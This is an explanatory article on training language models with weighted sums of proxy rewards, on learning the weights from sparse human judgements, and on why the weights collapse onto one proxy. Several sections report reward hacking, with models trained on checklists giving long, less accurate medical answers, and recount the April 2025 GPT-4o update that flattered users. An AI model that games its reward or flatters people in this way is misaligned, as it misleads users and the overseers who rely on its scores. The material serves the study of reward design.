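# Reward proxy failures when learning metric weights from sparse human feedback

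## What is a reward built from weighted proxies?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs. A scoring rule gives each output a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The policy is the behaviour being trained. For a language model, a program that writes text, the policy is which words it tends to produce for which request.

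The method needs a reward for every output, but usually only a person can judge whether an output is what the designers want. A person can tell whether a summary is good, but nobody can read every summary that a training run produces. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback as one of the method's fundamental limits. Designers therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the true goal. Here, the true goal is what the people giving feedback want. Possible proxies include the length of a text and the score it gets from a second language model set up as a judge.

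A single proxy usually captures only part of the goal. For example, a short summary can be wrong, or it can be accurate but leave out the main point. Combining several proxies covers more of the goal and lets designers see which proxy went up, which they can't tell from a single overall grade.

### The composite reward

The usual way to combine proxies is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

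R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

Here r1 to rK are the scores of one output on K proxies, w1 to wK are the weights, and R is the composite reward, the number that the training algorithm receives. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), on training language models with several rewards at once, gives this sum as the standard approach, with weights of zero or more. Making the weights sum to one is convenient because each weight is then a share. This doesn't change the ranking of outputs, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

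Suppose an assistant summarises documents, and three proxies score each summary from 0 to 1. They are factual consistency (whether the document supports what the summary states), coverage (how many of the main points appear) and brevity. The assistant writes two summaries of the same document. Summary A is careful and short, while summary B is long and thorough but has a few mistakes. The last two columns show the composite reward under two sets of weights, each listed in the order consistency, coverage, brevity.

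| Summary | Factual consistency | Coverage | Brevity | R, weights 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | R, weights 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Both columns have the same summaries and scores, but training would push the assistant towards A under one set of weights and towards B under the other. In a weighted sum, a high score on one proxy can also offset low scores on others. With 0.7 of the weight on coverage, B gains 0.28 from its extra points and loses only 0.10 for its mistakes and length.

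*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this compensation as the weak point of weighted sums in medical advice, where getting the urgent decision right may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water. One model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

### Two loops

Training a policy on a composite reward whose weights can change involves two loops, one inside the other.

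The inner loop trains the policy without human involvement. The assistant writes several summaries of the same document, the proxies score them, and the formula combines each summary's scores into a single R. The algorithm then makes the summaries with above-average R more likely, and the loop repeats with the next documents.

The outer loop changes the weights. Occasionally a person rates one of the summaries, and a procedure called the weight learner compares the rating with the proxy scores. If the person marks B down for an invented figure even though B had a high composite reward, that rating is a reason to move weight from coverage to factual consistency. The inner loop then continues with the new weights.

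Feedback is sparse when human judgements are few compared with the outputs the policy trains on. In the running example, a person rates one summary in a thousand. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 300 steps, or 153,600 responses in all. A summarising assistant on that schedule would receive about 154 human ratings, roughly one for every two steps of training. Three weights that sum to one have only two free values, but 154 ratings may still be too few to learn them because the ratings are noisy and the policy keeps changing while they come in.

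The loops also affect each other, because new weights change what the assistant writes and therefore what the next person rates. Casper and colleagues describe the same circularity in ordinary training from human feedback, where developers collect ratings, fit a model of the ratings, train the policy against that model, and repeat. *JudgePanel* (2026), which describes training a small judge model on several rewards, updates the weights at fixed intervals. Frequent updates respond faster, while rarer ones give the policy more time to learn from the current weights. Its outer loop involves no people, though, and adjusts the weights according to how far each reward is from a target.

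Many systems have no outer loop during training because their designers fix the weights beforehand. Much of the experimental evidence on composite rewards comes from these systems.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and overoptimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on training from human feedback, quotes this alongside the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, among summaries written by editors, the shorter ones may well be better because good editors cut unnecessary words, but a policy trained only to write short summaries would score highest by writing nothing.

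Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true goal gets worse. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so this can happen without the system intending it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe a case similar to the summarising assistant. They trained a language model on medical questions with a weighted checklist as the reward, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. When the judges could see the checklist, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The experiment shows a model hacking a composite reward,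 though the judges were models rather than people. Because the checklist weights stayed fixed, it does not show what happens when weights change.

Overoptimisation means training on a proxy past the point where improving it stops helping the true goal. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy doesn't quite measure the true goal.

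A run by Mahmoud and colleagues with a cheap, error-prone judge model follows this pattern. The score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward did not reflect this decline and was highest at or near the end. Overoptimisation and reward hacking overlap, and the later part of this run was both, but the term "overoptimisation" draws attention to when training should have stopped.

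### Weight collapse and proxy dominance

Using several proxies protects against the faults of any one of them only while more than one influences training. Proxy collapse is the loss of that protection, and it takes two forms. In weight collapse, the weight learner moves nearly all the weight to one proxy. In proxy dominance, the weights are still spread out, but one proxy still drives the training updates.

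Weight collapse is easy to measure. The effective number of proxies is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

N = 1 / (w1² + w2² + ... + wK²)

With three equal weights, the squared weights add up to one third, so N is 3. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so N is about 2.6. If the learned weights then drift to 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, the sum is 0.9414 and N falls to about 1.06. The reward still includes three proxies, but the assistant now trains almost entirely on coverage.

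This number does not capture proxy dominance, because the inner loop compares outputs with one another. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* describes the common method, which subtracts the average composite reward of all the answers to a prompt from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. Any part of the reward that is the same for every answer cancels out. Suppose eight summaries of a document all score 0.95 for factual consistency and 0.8 for brevity, while their coverage ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. Each proxy has a weight of one third and N is exactly 3, yet coverage alone decides which summaries the training reinforces.

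Differences in scale can also give one reward more influence than another, even when their weights are equal. *SAW* (2026), a paper on changing weights during training, includes a task where the reward for correct format is 0 or 1 and the reward for correct content is between −3 and 3. In an equally weighted sum, the content reward can change the total by six times as much.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward gain of a criterion as the average score of answers that truly satisfy it minus the average score of answers that do not. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain. For one judge model, the paper reports gains with a mean of about 22 and a variance of about 86 (a standard deviation of roughly 9), so criteria with equal weights had quite unequal influence. In the summarising example, gains of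 0.1 for consistency, 0.6 for coverage and 0.1 for brevity would give coverage three quarters of the total influence at equal weights.

### Where designers use such rewards

Language-model training now makes heavy use of rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model scores item by item. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical form. Each question about a recording has its own checklist, whose item weights sum to one, and the judge model scores each item 0 or 1.

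A long checklist can be less varied than it looks. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 rubric items by type, they found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% was on items that check its correctness or penalise unwanted content. The effective number of proxies would be high for such a checklist because it counts each item separately, even though most of the items favour answers that include more.

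Other developers combine a few broad scores. A second task in *SAW* uses two, quality and conciseness, which a judge model rates from 0 to 10. Commercial systems do this too, and the best-documented failure is probably the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which ChatGPT flattered its users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the balance between the signals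 had changed.

Recommender systems use the same arithmetic, often without reinforcement learning, and rank items by the weighted sum. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the formula that X, formerly Twitter, made public in 2023. It multiplied the predicted probability of a reply by 13.5, that of a retweet by 1.0 and that of a like by 0.5, among other terms. Counting only those three terms, replies had 90% of the weight, for an effective number of 1.2. That figure probably overstates the imbalance, because people reply less often than they like, and a large weight on a small probability may contribute little. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change their weights frequently and that Twitter had already revised its file once since the release. In August 2026 X published new weights, which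 lowered the reply weight to 5.0.

*GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranking model that uses several reward models as proxies for long-term satisfaction. In this model, the reward scores determine how much each training example counts.

Pinterest uses something close to the outer loop. Its engineers want people to keep coming back, but Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that evidence of whether people return is sparse and late. The engineers rank items by a weighted sum of predicted actions and search for the weights separately from training the ranking model. They added a penalty for items that people open and abandon within a second. The overall figures improved at first, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users, so the engineers had to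 set a different time limit for that group and retune the weights.

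## How are the weights learned from human judgements?

People can rate single outputs, choose between two, or name what decided their choice. Each kind of judgement requires a different formula for learning the weights, but the aim is always to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements. Some methods fit the weights once before training starts, while others update them as judgements come in.

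### Regression on ratings

If people rate outputs on a scale, linear regression can find the weights. Let yi be the rating of output i and rik its score on proxy k. Least squares picks the weights, and a constant b, that minimise the total squared error:

sum over i of (yi − b − w1 ri1 − ... − wK riK)²

Each weight measures how much ratings rise with one proxy while the others stay the same. Suppose that, among summaries with equal coverage and brevity, those scoring 0.1 higher for factual consistency get ratings 0.05 higher on average. The weight on consistency is then 0.5. The formula doesn't keep the weights positive or make them sum to one, so designers have to add those constraints or rescale afterwards.

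Regression is unreliable when two proxies rise and fall together, because the ratings can't show which of them people cared about. Ridge regression addresses this by adding a penalty, λ(w1² + ... + wK²), where λ is a number the designer picks. With two identical proxies, a weight of 0.6 on one fits the ratings exactly as well as 0.3 on each, so plain least squares can't separate the two options. The squared weights add up to 0.36 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so ridge regression splits the weight.

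*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses ridge regression to break a new reward function down into existing ones. The method scores a small sample of responses with the new reward and the old ones, subtracts each prompt's average from the scores, as the inner loop does, and fits the weights. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the sample is varied enough and the ridge penalty λ is zero, the fit recovers the true weights. But the new reward is a function that can score as many responses as needed, which people can't do. The subtraction also needs ratings for several responses to the same prompt, and a summarising assistant that gets one rating per thousand summaries would rarely have two for the same document.

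### AutoMetrics: a fit to about 80 labels

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies regression to small amounts of human feedback. It first collects candidate proxies. By default, a language model writes 17 new metrics for the task, each scored by a judge model, and the system adds them to a bank of 48 existing metrics. A search step then cuts the pool to the 30 that look most relevant.

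Thirty overlapping metrics are too many for ordinary least squares on 80 labels, so the system uses partial least squares. It rescales every metric to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then finds the weights w that maximise

cov(Xw, y)², with w1² + ... + wK² = 1

where X holds the metric scores, y holds the human labels and cov is the covariance. A second, one-variable regression converts the combined score Xw into a predicted label.

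Solving this problem gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the labels. Correlations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 would give shares of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, making the effective number of proxies about 2.5. The fit therefore gives some weight to every metric that correlates with the labels, but it doesn't discount duplicates, so two near-copies of a metric both get nearly full weight.

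The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the weights again. It then drops any newly written metric that correlates negatively with the labels, since the language model wrote these to reward quality. Existing metrics can keep a negative weight, which length might have when people want concise text.

Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and the people rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means that they agree on about two pairs in three. These are the results with Qwen3-32B as the judge model:

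| Task | Human judgement | AutoMetrics | Judge model with the annotators' instructions | Best existing metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | Rating, 1–100 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.246 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | Rating, 1–5 | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.193 |
| Code completion | Edit accepted or rejected | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.138 |
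| Travel planning | Rating, 1–5 | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.074 |

AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks, but mostly by small margins. On four of them, its 95% interval overlaps the runner-up's. On travel planning, the runner-up scored 0.353 without any human labels, using a language model to choose both the criteria and the weights. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on travel planning, no better than chance.

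Another test, on development data, compared using five metrics with using only the single best one. The five metrics did better on three tasks, but the single metric did slightly better on chatbot helpfulness (0.393 against 0.387) and travel planning (0.356 against 0.329). So putting all the weight on one metric does not always reduce agreement with people on existing outputs. This result is weak evidence of what happens after a policy has trained on the metric.

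To find out how many labels the method needs, Ryan and colleagues fitted it on between 5 and 160 labels, and up to 640 on two larger datasets. Correlation rose until about 80 labels and then levelled off. Below 80, most of the shortfall came from fits varying widely between small samples. Adding candidate metrics could also lower the correlation. For travel planning, with only 37 training examples, the newly written metrics reached a correlation of 0.433 alone and 0.329 with the existing ones added. Ryan and colleagues explain that with many weak candidates and few labels, some metrics match the labels by chance. The system therefore leaves out the existing metrics when it has fewer than 80 labels, and prints a warning when the final correlation is not statistically significant. They also recommend that an expert check for spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses.

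A case study used the fitted metrics as a target for improving an airline-booking agent. The labels came from an automatic check of whether the agent had completed its task, with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. The filter removed two of the five selected metrics because their coefficients were negative. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's prompt to score well on the remaining three. Success on new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. It reached 68% when the optimiser used the automatic check itself, but the gap between the two results was within the margin of error. Rewriting a prompt probably puts less optimisation pressure on the metrics than a long reinforcement learning run.

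### Choices between two outputs

Rating scales have the drawback that one person's 7 may be another's 5. Asking people which of two outputs is better avoids this. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w1 d1 + ... + wK dK)))

Here dk is A's score on proxy k minus B's, and β sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to one, the weighted difference can't exceed 1. Without β, even the largest difference would give A only a 73% chance of being chosen.

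The learner searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. It can update the weights one comparison at a time. If a person picks A, it adds ηβ(1 − P)dk to each weight k, where η is a small step size.

In the running example of two summaries, suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and β is 5. The weighted difference is 0.06 − 0.28 + 0.04 = −0.18, so the model gives A a 29% chance of being picked. The person picks A because B contains an invented figure. With η at 0.05, the update multiplies each difference by 0.05 × 5 × 0.71, or about 0.178, and adds the result to the corresponding weight. Dividing the new weights by their sum makes them add up to one again.

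| Proxy | A minus B | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 0.3 | 0.20 | +0.053 | 0.24 |
| Coverage | −0.4 | 0.70 | −0.071 | 0.60 |
| Brevity | 0.4 | 0.10 | +0.071 | 0.16 |

The new weights give A a 38% chance. The weight on brevity rose more than the weight on factual consistency because the two summaries differ more in brevity, even though the invented figure was the only reason for the choice. Only other comparisons, such as one between an accurate long summary and a short one with mistakes, can correct this. The factor (1 − P) also makes the weight changes smaller as predictions improve. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, the changes would have been about a fourteenth as large.

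*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that real preferences may not have the structure the model assumes. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Using a weighted sum of proxies as the score restricts the model further, because it can't represent a reader for whom one invented figure ruins a summary, however good the rest is.

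### REMOR: fitted weights used for training

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, fitted weights to people's choices between peer reviews of scientific papers, then used the weighted reward to train a language model. The reward has nine proxies. Eight each measure how much of a review is one kind of sentence, such as criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth is METEOR, a text-matching score from machine translation, used here to measure how closely a review matches the manuscript.

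The judgements came from people who compared reviews of the same paper, some by humans and some by AI systems, and voted for one or declared a tie. The paper tries several fits. One is ordinary Bradley-Terry, and another is an adapted version that treats ties as a third outcome and keeps the weights positive. A third approach uses convex optimisation:

minimise c1 + ... + c9, with every ck ≥ 0 and a total of at most 1, so that the preferred review in each vote scores higher

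The formula as printed makes no allowance for votes that contradict one another. The raw weights in the paper's appendix also break two of the constraints, because one weight is negative and together they add up to about 2.7. The actual calculation must therefore have differed from the formula.

After each fit, Taechoyotin and Acuna rescaled the weights to sum to nine and gave every proxy a weight of at least 0.01. The table shows four of the fits, with the effective number of proxies calculated from the published weights. F1 measures how well a fit predicted votes that were not used in fitting, where 1 is perfect. The test used 130 samples.

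| Fit | METEOR's weight, out of 9 | Effective number of proxies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.34 | 6.6 | 0.33 |
| Convex optimisation | 3.70 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Adapted Bradley-Terry, scaled | 7.42 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Adapted Bradley-Terry | 8.67 | 1.1 | 0.57 |

They chose the last fit for training because it predicted the votes best. The weights had collapsed before training began, with suggestions at 0.16, importance and relevance at 0.11, and the other six proxies, including criticism, at the minimum.

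The raw weights somewhat exaggerate METEOR's dominance, because METEOR scores are tiny. Human reviews averaged 0.026 on METEOR and 0.558 on discussion of materials and methods, so METEOR needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the reward. Even allowing for this, METEOR contributed about four fifths of the final reward and about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning in the model trained on the fitted weights.

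Taechoyotin and Acuna trained a second model with equal weights. Across about 5,500 papers, it scored higher than the first on all eight other proxies, including the two that the voters had also favoured. When they read samples, they found that the model with fitted weights wrote long, repetitive reviews that were hard to follow as a whole. They blamed METEOR, because a review would have to contain everything in the manuscript to get a perfect score. They preferred the equal-weight model but did not run a blind comparison with other readers. If their impression is right, the weights that best predicted people's votes on existing reviews were worse for training than equal weights.

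### Online updates

Online methods change the weights after each judgement or small batch. The simplest, exponential weights, multiplies each proxy's weight by exp(−η × loss), then rescales the weights so that they sum to one (*Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, 2026). The loss measures how badly that proxy did in the latest round.

For the summarising assistant, a proxy's loss could be 1 if it ranks a pair differently from the person and 0 if it agrees. When the person prefers A to B, consistency and brevity agree and coverage does not. With η at 0.2, coverage's weight is multiplied by 0.82. After rescaling, coverage's weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.66, and the other two have risen from 0.2 to 0.23 and from 0.1 to 0.11.

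The exponentiated-gradient update has the same form but replaces each proxy's own loss with the slope of a loss for the whole mixture. With the Bradley-Terry loss, when the person chooses A, the update multiplies weight k by exp(ηβ(1 − P)dk). For the same comparison and η, the weights become 0.27, 0.58 and 0.15. Multiplying also keeps every weight positive without a separate rule.

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses multiplicative updates without human judgements, to decide which of several rewards to train on. After each phase, the algorithm compares an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well it can do on each reward, and adjusts the sampling probabilities according to the gap between them. The aim is presumably to spend more time on rewards it has not yet learned well.

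A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that picks one option per round and learns only how well that option did. Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, treated each metric as an option and used a bandit algorithm called Exp3. In each round, their system:

1. picks metric i with probability p(i) = (1 − γ) wi / (w1 + ... + wK) + γ/K;
2. trains the policy on that metric alone, for 10 or 100 batches depending on the task;
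3. scores the policy on validation data with all the metrics, scales each score to between 0 and 1 using recent results, and averages them to get a payoff r;
4. multiplies wi by exp(γr / (K p(i))) and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Dividing by p(i) corrects for the system trying some metrics less often than others. With three equally weighted metrics, γ = 0.1 and a payoff of 0.8, the chosen metric's weight rises by about 8%, and its probability rises from 33.3% to 34.9%. The γ/K term guarantees every metric a minimum probability, here 3.3%. Each probability is a metric's chance of being picked, but over many rounds these probabilities act much like weights in a sum.

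Pasunuru and colleagues tested the method on writing questions about a passage and on turning structured data into text. For question writing, people rated 200 outputs for relevance on a five-point scale. The bandit's outputs averaged 4.56, compared with 4.40 for training on the metrics in turn and 4.28 for training on one metric alone. The bandit's most likely choice changed several times in this run and included every metric for at least a few rounds, so the bandit did not settle on one. However, its reward came from validation metrics, and people judged only the finished systems. The same algorithm could use an average human rating as its reward, but every round would then need new ratings.

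### Weights that change with the prompt

All these methods learn one set of weights for every request. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that this is too rigid, because safety should count for a lot on prompts likely to elicit harmful answers and very little on requests for help with maths. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores each response on 19 objectives learned from human and machine ratings. A small network called a gate takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one.

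The gate was trained on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, with β starting at 100 and the 19 scores kept fixed. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 comparisons each, about ten million counting repeats, so the feedback was not sparse.

Most of the 19 objectives correlated strongly with length. Non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that the proxies share, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective. They chose each multiple so that the adjusted objective had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the gate, because the 19 objectives were also new.

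A gate also makes collapse harder to spot. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for inspecting reward models, warns that any single set of weights for ArmoRM would be misleading because the gate's output varies with the prompt. Suppose a gate puts all its weight on consistency for a third of prompts, on coverage for another third and on brevity for the rest. The average weights are equal and their effective number is 3, yet the score for each prompt depends on a single proxy. The effective number therefore has to be calculated separately for each prompt.

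### Weights from stated reasons

A choice between A and B leaves open what decided it, as the invented figure showed. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, propose asking. Each person, or group of people, looks at two responses, names the objective on which they differ most, and picks the better response on that objective. The model of how people name objectives is

P(naming objective k) ∝ exp(wk × |dk|)

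where ∝ means "proportional to". An objective is more likely to come up if it matters more to the person or if the responses differ more on it. The learner picks the non-negative weights, summing to one, that best fit the objectives people named, and averages each new estimate with the earlier ones.

The naming probabilities depend heavily on the scale of the scores. For summaries A and B, weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 give probabilities of 31%, 39% and 30%, so coverage is named only slightly more often than the others despite having 70% of the weight. It would take many answers to tell these weights from equal ones. If the scores ran from 0 to 10 instead, coverage would be named 83% of the time.

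Xiong and Singh prove that a training method using these estimates approaches the best policy as the number of rounds grows, if the best policy and the starting policy differ by some minimum amount on every objective. Their experiments use preset weights, so they don't show whether people name objectives the way the formula assumes.

### What keeps weight on several proxies

Whether a method tends to keep several proxies depends mainly on the loss it minimises. Regression and Bradley-Terry fitting both measure the error of the combined reward. If people's ratings follow a 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 mixture plus noise, any other weights predict worse on average, so moving all the weight to coverage would increase the error. With enough varied data, the fit will come close to the true mixture. ArmoRM's gate uses the same loss for each prompt, and the exponentiated-gradient update keeps the same optimum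 when it uses the Bradley-Terry loss. Fitting to stated reasons works similarly, since weights that ignore an objective people often name fit their answers badly. None of these methods guarantees that the weight stays spread across proxies, and REMOR's most concentrated weights came from a variant of Bradley-Terry.

When each proxy has its own loss, exponential weights favour the single proxy with the smallest loss over any mixture. The total loss for a mixture is w1 L1 + ... + wK LK, where Lk is proxy k's accumulated loss. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member, so the total is lowest when all the weight is on the proxy with the smallest loss. Suppose coverage alone agrees with 70% of a person's choices, consistency with 65% and brevity with 60%. The best weighting under this loss puts everything on coverage, even if a mixture of the three would agree with 90%.

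Exp3 has the same optimum when payoffs stay constant, except that it gives every metric a minimum probability. With three metrics and γ at 0.1, one metric can still be chosen 93% of the time, which is an effective number of about 1.15 metrics. In DORB, the payoffs changed as the policy improved, which may be why the leading metric kept changing.

Designers can also add a ridge penalty, λ(w1² + ... + wK²), to favour more even weights. When the weights sum to one, this penalty equals λ divided by the effective number of proxies, so it directly penalises concentration. A penalty on the plain sum of the weights, like the one in REMOR's convex fit, can't do this because, for non-negative weights with a fixed total, it is the same however they are spread.

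## Why can the weights end up on a single proxy?

Exponential weights favour a single proxy because each proxy earns its own score. The same thing happens with any weight learner that maximises a quantity linear in the weights. Let ck be the credit that proxy k earns in one round. For the summarising assistant, the credit could be the share of recent comparisons in which the proxy ranked two summaries the way a person did. The learner then looks for the weights that maximise

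w1 c1 + w2 c2 + ... + wK cK, with every wk ≥ 0 and a sum of one

Moving a small amount of weight δ from proxy j to proxy i changes this total by δ(ci − cj), which is an increase if proxy i has the higher credit. The credits don't depend on the weights, so each further move of the same size increases the total by the same amount, and the learner does best by moving all of proxy j's weight to proxy i. Repeating this for every pair leaves all the weight on the proxy with the highest credit.

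With three proxies, the allowed weights form a triangle. The centre is equal weights, and each corner puts all the weight on one proxy. A linear function of the weights is a flat surface over the triangle, so if it tilts, it is highest at a corner. If all the credits are equal, the surface is level, so every set of weights is equally good and nothing keeps the learner at equal weights.

The argument fails when the quantity being optimized is curved. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), on training models to reason about video, describes an algorithm that involves both the linear and the curved case. It chooses weights to minimize the length of the combined update direction, which is a quadratic problem. Each step solves a linear version of the problem, whose answer always puts all the weight on one reward, and then moves the weights only part of the way toward that answer. The benefit of shifting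 weight shrinks as the weight moves, so the final answer can be a mixture. Least squares and Bradley-Terry fits of the combined reward can keep several proxies for the same reason.

Linear quantities arise easily in practice. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that would make the next training step improve all the objectives as much as possible. They approximated the improvement by its first-order term, which is linear in the weights. An objective's credit in this term is the inner product of its gradient (the direction of change in the policy that raises the objective fastest) with the sum of all the gradients. Maximizing this term alone would put all the weight on one objective at every step. Lu and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the previous weights, which gives an exponentiated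 update.

### How quickly the leader takes over

The exponentiated update multiplies each weight by exp(η ck) and rescales. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio of two weights, so after T updates

wi / wj = (starting ratio) × exp(η × (total credit of i − total credit of j))

For a given step size, the ratio between two weights that start equal depends only on the difference in their proxies' total credit. Suppose all three proxies start with equal weights, the step size η is 1, and coverage receives 0.6 credit per update while factual consistency and brevity each receive 0.5. If credit is the rate of agreement with people, 0.5 is chance level. After 50 updates, coverage has 5 more total credit than each of the others, so its weight is exp(5), or about 148, times each of theirs.

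| Updates | Coverage's weight | Each other weight | Effective number of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 1.03 |

A smaller advantage only delays the collapse. With credits of 0.51, 0.5 and 0.5, coverage's weight reaches 98.7% after 500 updates. Halving the step size doubles the number of updates needed. If the assistant's 154 judgements in a run were all comparisons and the learner updated after every third one, it would make 51 updates, enough for the collapse in the table.

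The weights end up on a single proxy even faster if the learner adds the credits instead of multiplying by them. The learner adds η ck to each weight and then moves to the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints. With the same credits and step size, coverage's weight rises by 0.067 per update and the other two each fall by 0.033, reaching exactly zero after ten updates. *FedMOA* (2026), which trains reasoning models on several rewards across separate clients, uses an update of this form, although its credits measure something different.

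These calculations assume that the credits and the step size stay constant and that nothing pulls the weights back. The assumption that credits stay constant is the least realistic, because the policy changes with the weights.

### Noise can be enough

The weights can collapse onto one proxy even if it is no better than the others. Suppose all three proxies are equally good on average, but each credit contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. This is realistic for an update based on three comparisons, since averaging three coin flips gives about the same amount of noise.

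The difference between two credits then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. These differences add up in the logarithm of the weight ratio. The standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so after 100 updates at step size 1 the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.2. One standard deviation makes one weight about 70 times the other. With three proxies, average-sized gaps between their log weights would leave the top proxy with about 92% of the weight.

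The calculation holds only if the noise is independent between proxies and between updates. When two proxies tend to agree, part of the noise cancels. A correlation of 0.5 between their credits lowers the standard deviation to 3.0 and the corresponding ratio to about 20 to 1. A bias that lasts for many updates has the opposite effect, because it adds up in proportion to time.

Noise can also hide a real difference early on. An advantage of 0.1 per update grows in proportion to the number of updates, while noise grows only with the square root of that number, and the two are about equal after 18 updates. A given proxy with no advantage then has a 16% chance of being ahead of coverage, which falls to about 5% after 50 updates. With noise alone, a different proxy can take the lead later in the run, although the weights usually stay concentrated. An early lead is more serious if it changes what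 the learner receives later.

### The loop between the policy and the weight learner

Suppose the weight on coverage happens to grow larger than the others. The composite reward now depends mostly on coverage, so the policy learns to include every point, and eventually all of its summaries are long. A person who compares two of them can say which is better, but the choice gives almost no information about brevity because the two hardly differ in length.

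*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes this geometrically. When a person prefers one output to another, the preference rules out half of the possible directions for the weights. The boundary between the two halves is flat and perpendicular to the vector of differences in the outputs' proxy scores. If both outputs have the same brevity score, changing only brevity's weight never crosses that boundary, so the preference can't narrow down that weight.

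Small differences on a proxy give the learner almost as little information about its weight as no difference at all. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison gives about a weight grows with the square of the difference on that proxy, all else being equal. If typical differences in brevity fall from 0.4 to 0.04, the learner needs about a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate brevity's weight equally well.

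Another problem with agreement credits is that they can fall even when readers care about a metric as much as before. When two summaries are almost equally long, tiny measurement errors decide which one the brevity score ranks first, so the score's agreement with people drifts towards 50%. Brevity's credit could then fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If coverage stays at 0.6, the policy has created the gap in the table above, and the learner moves more weight to coverage.

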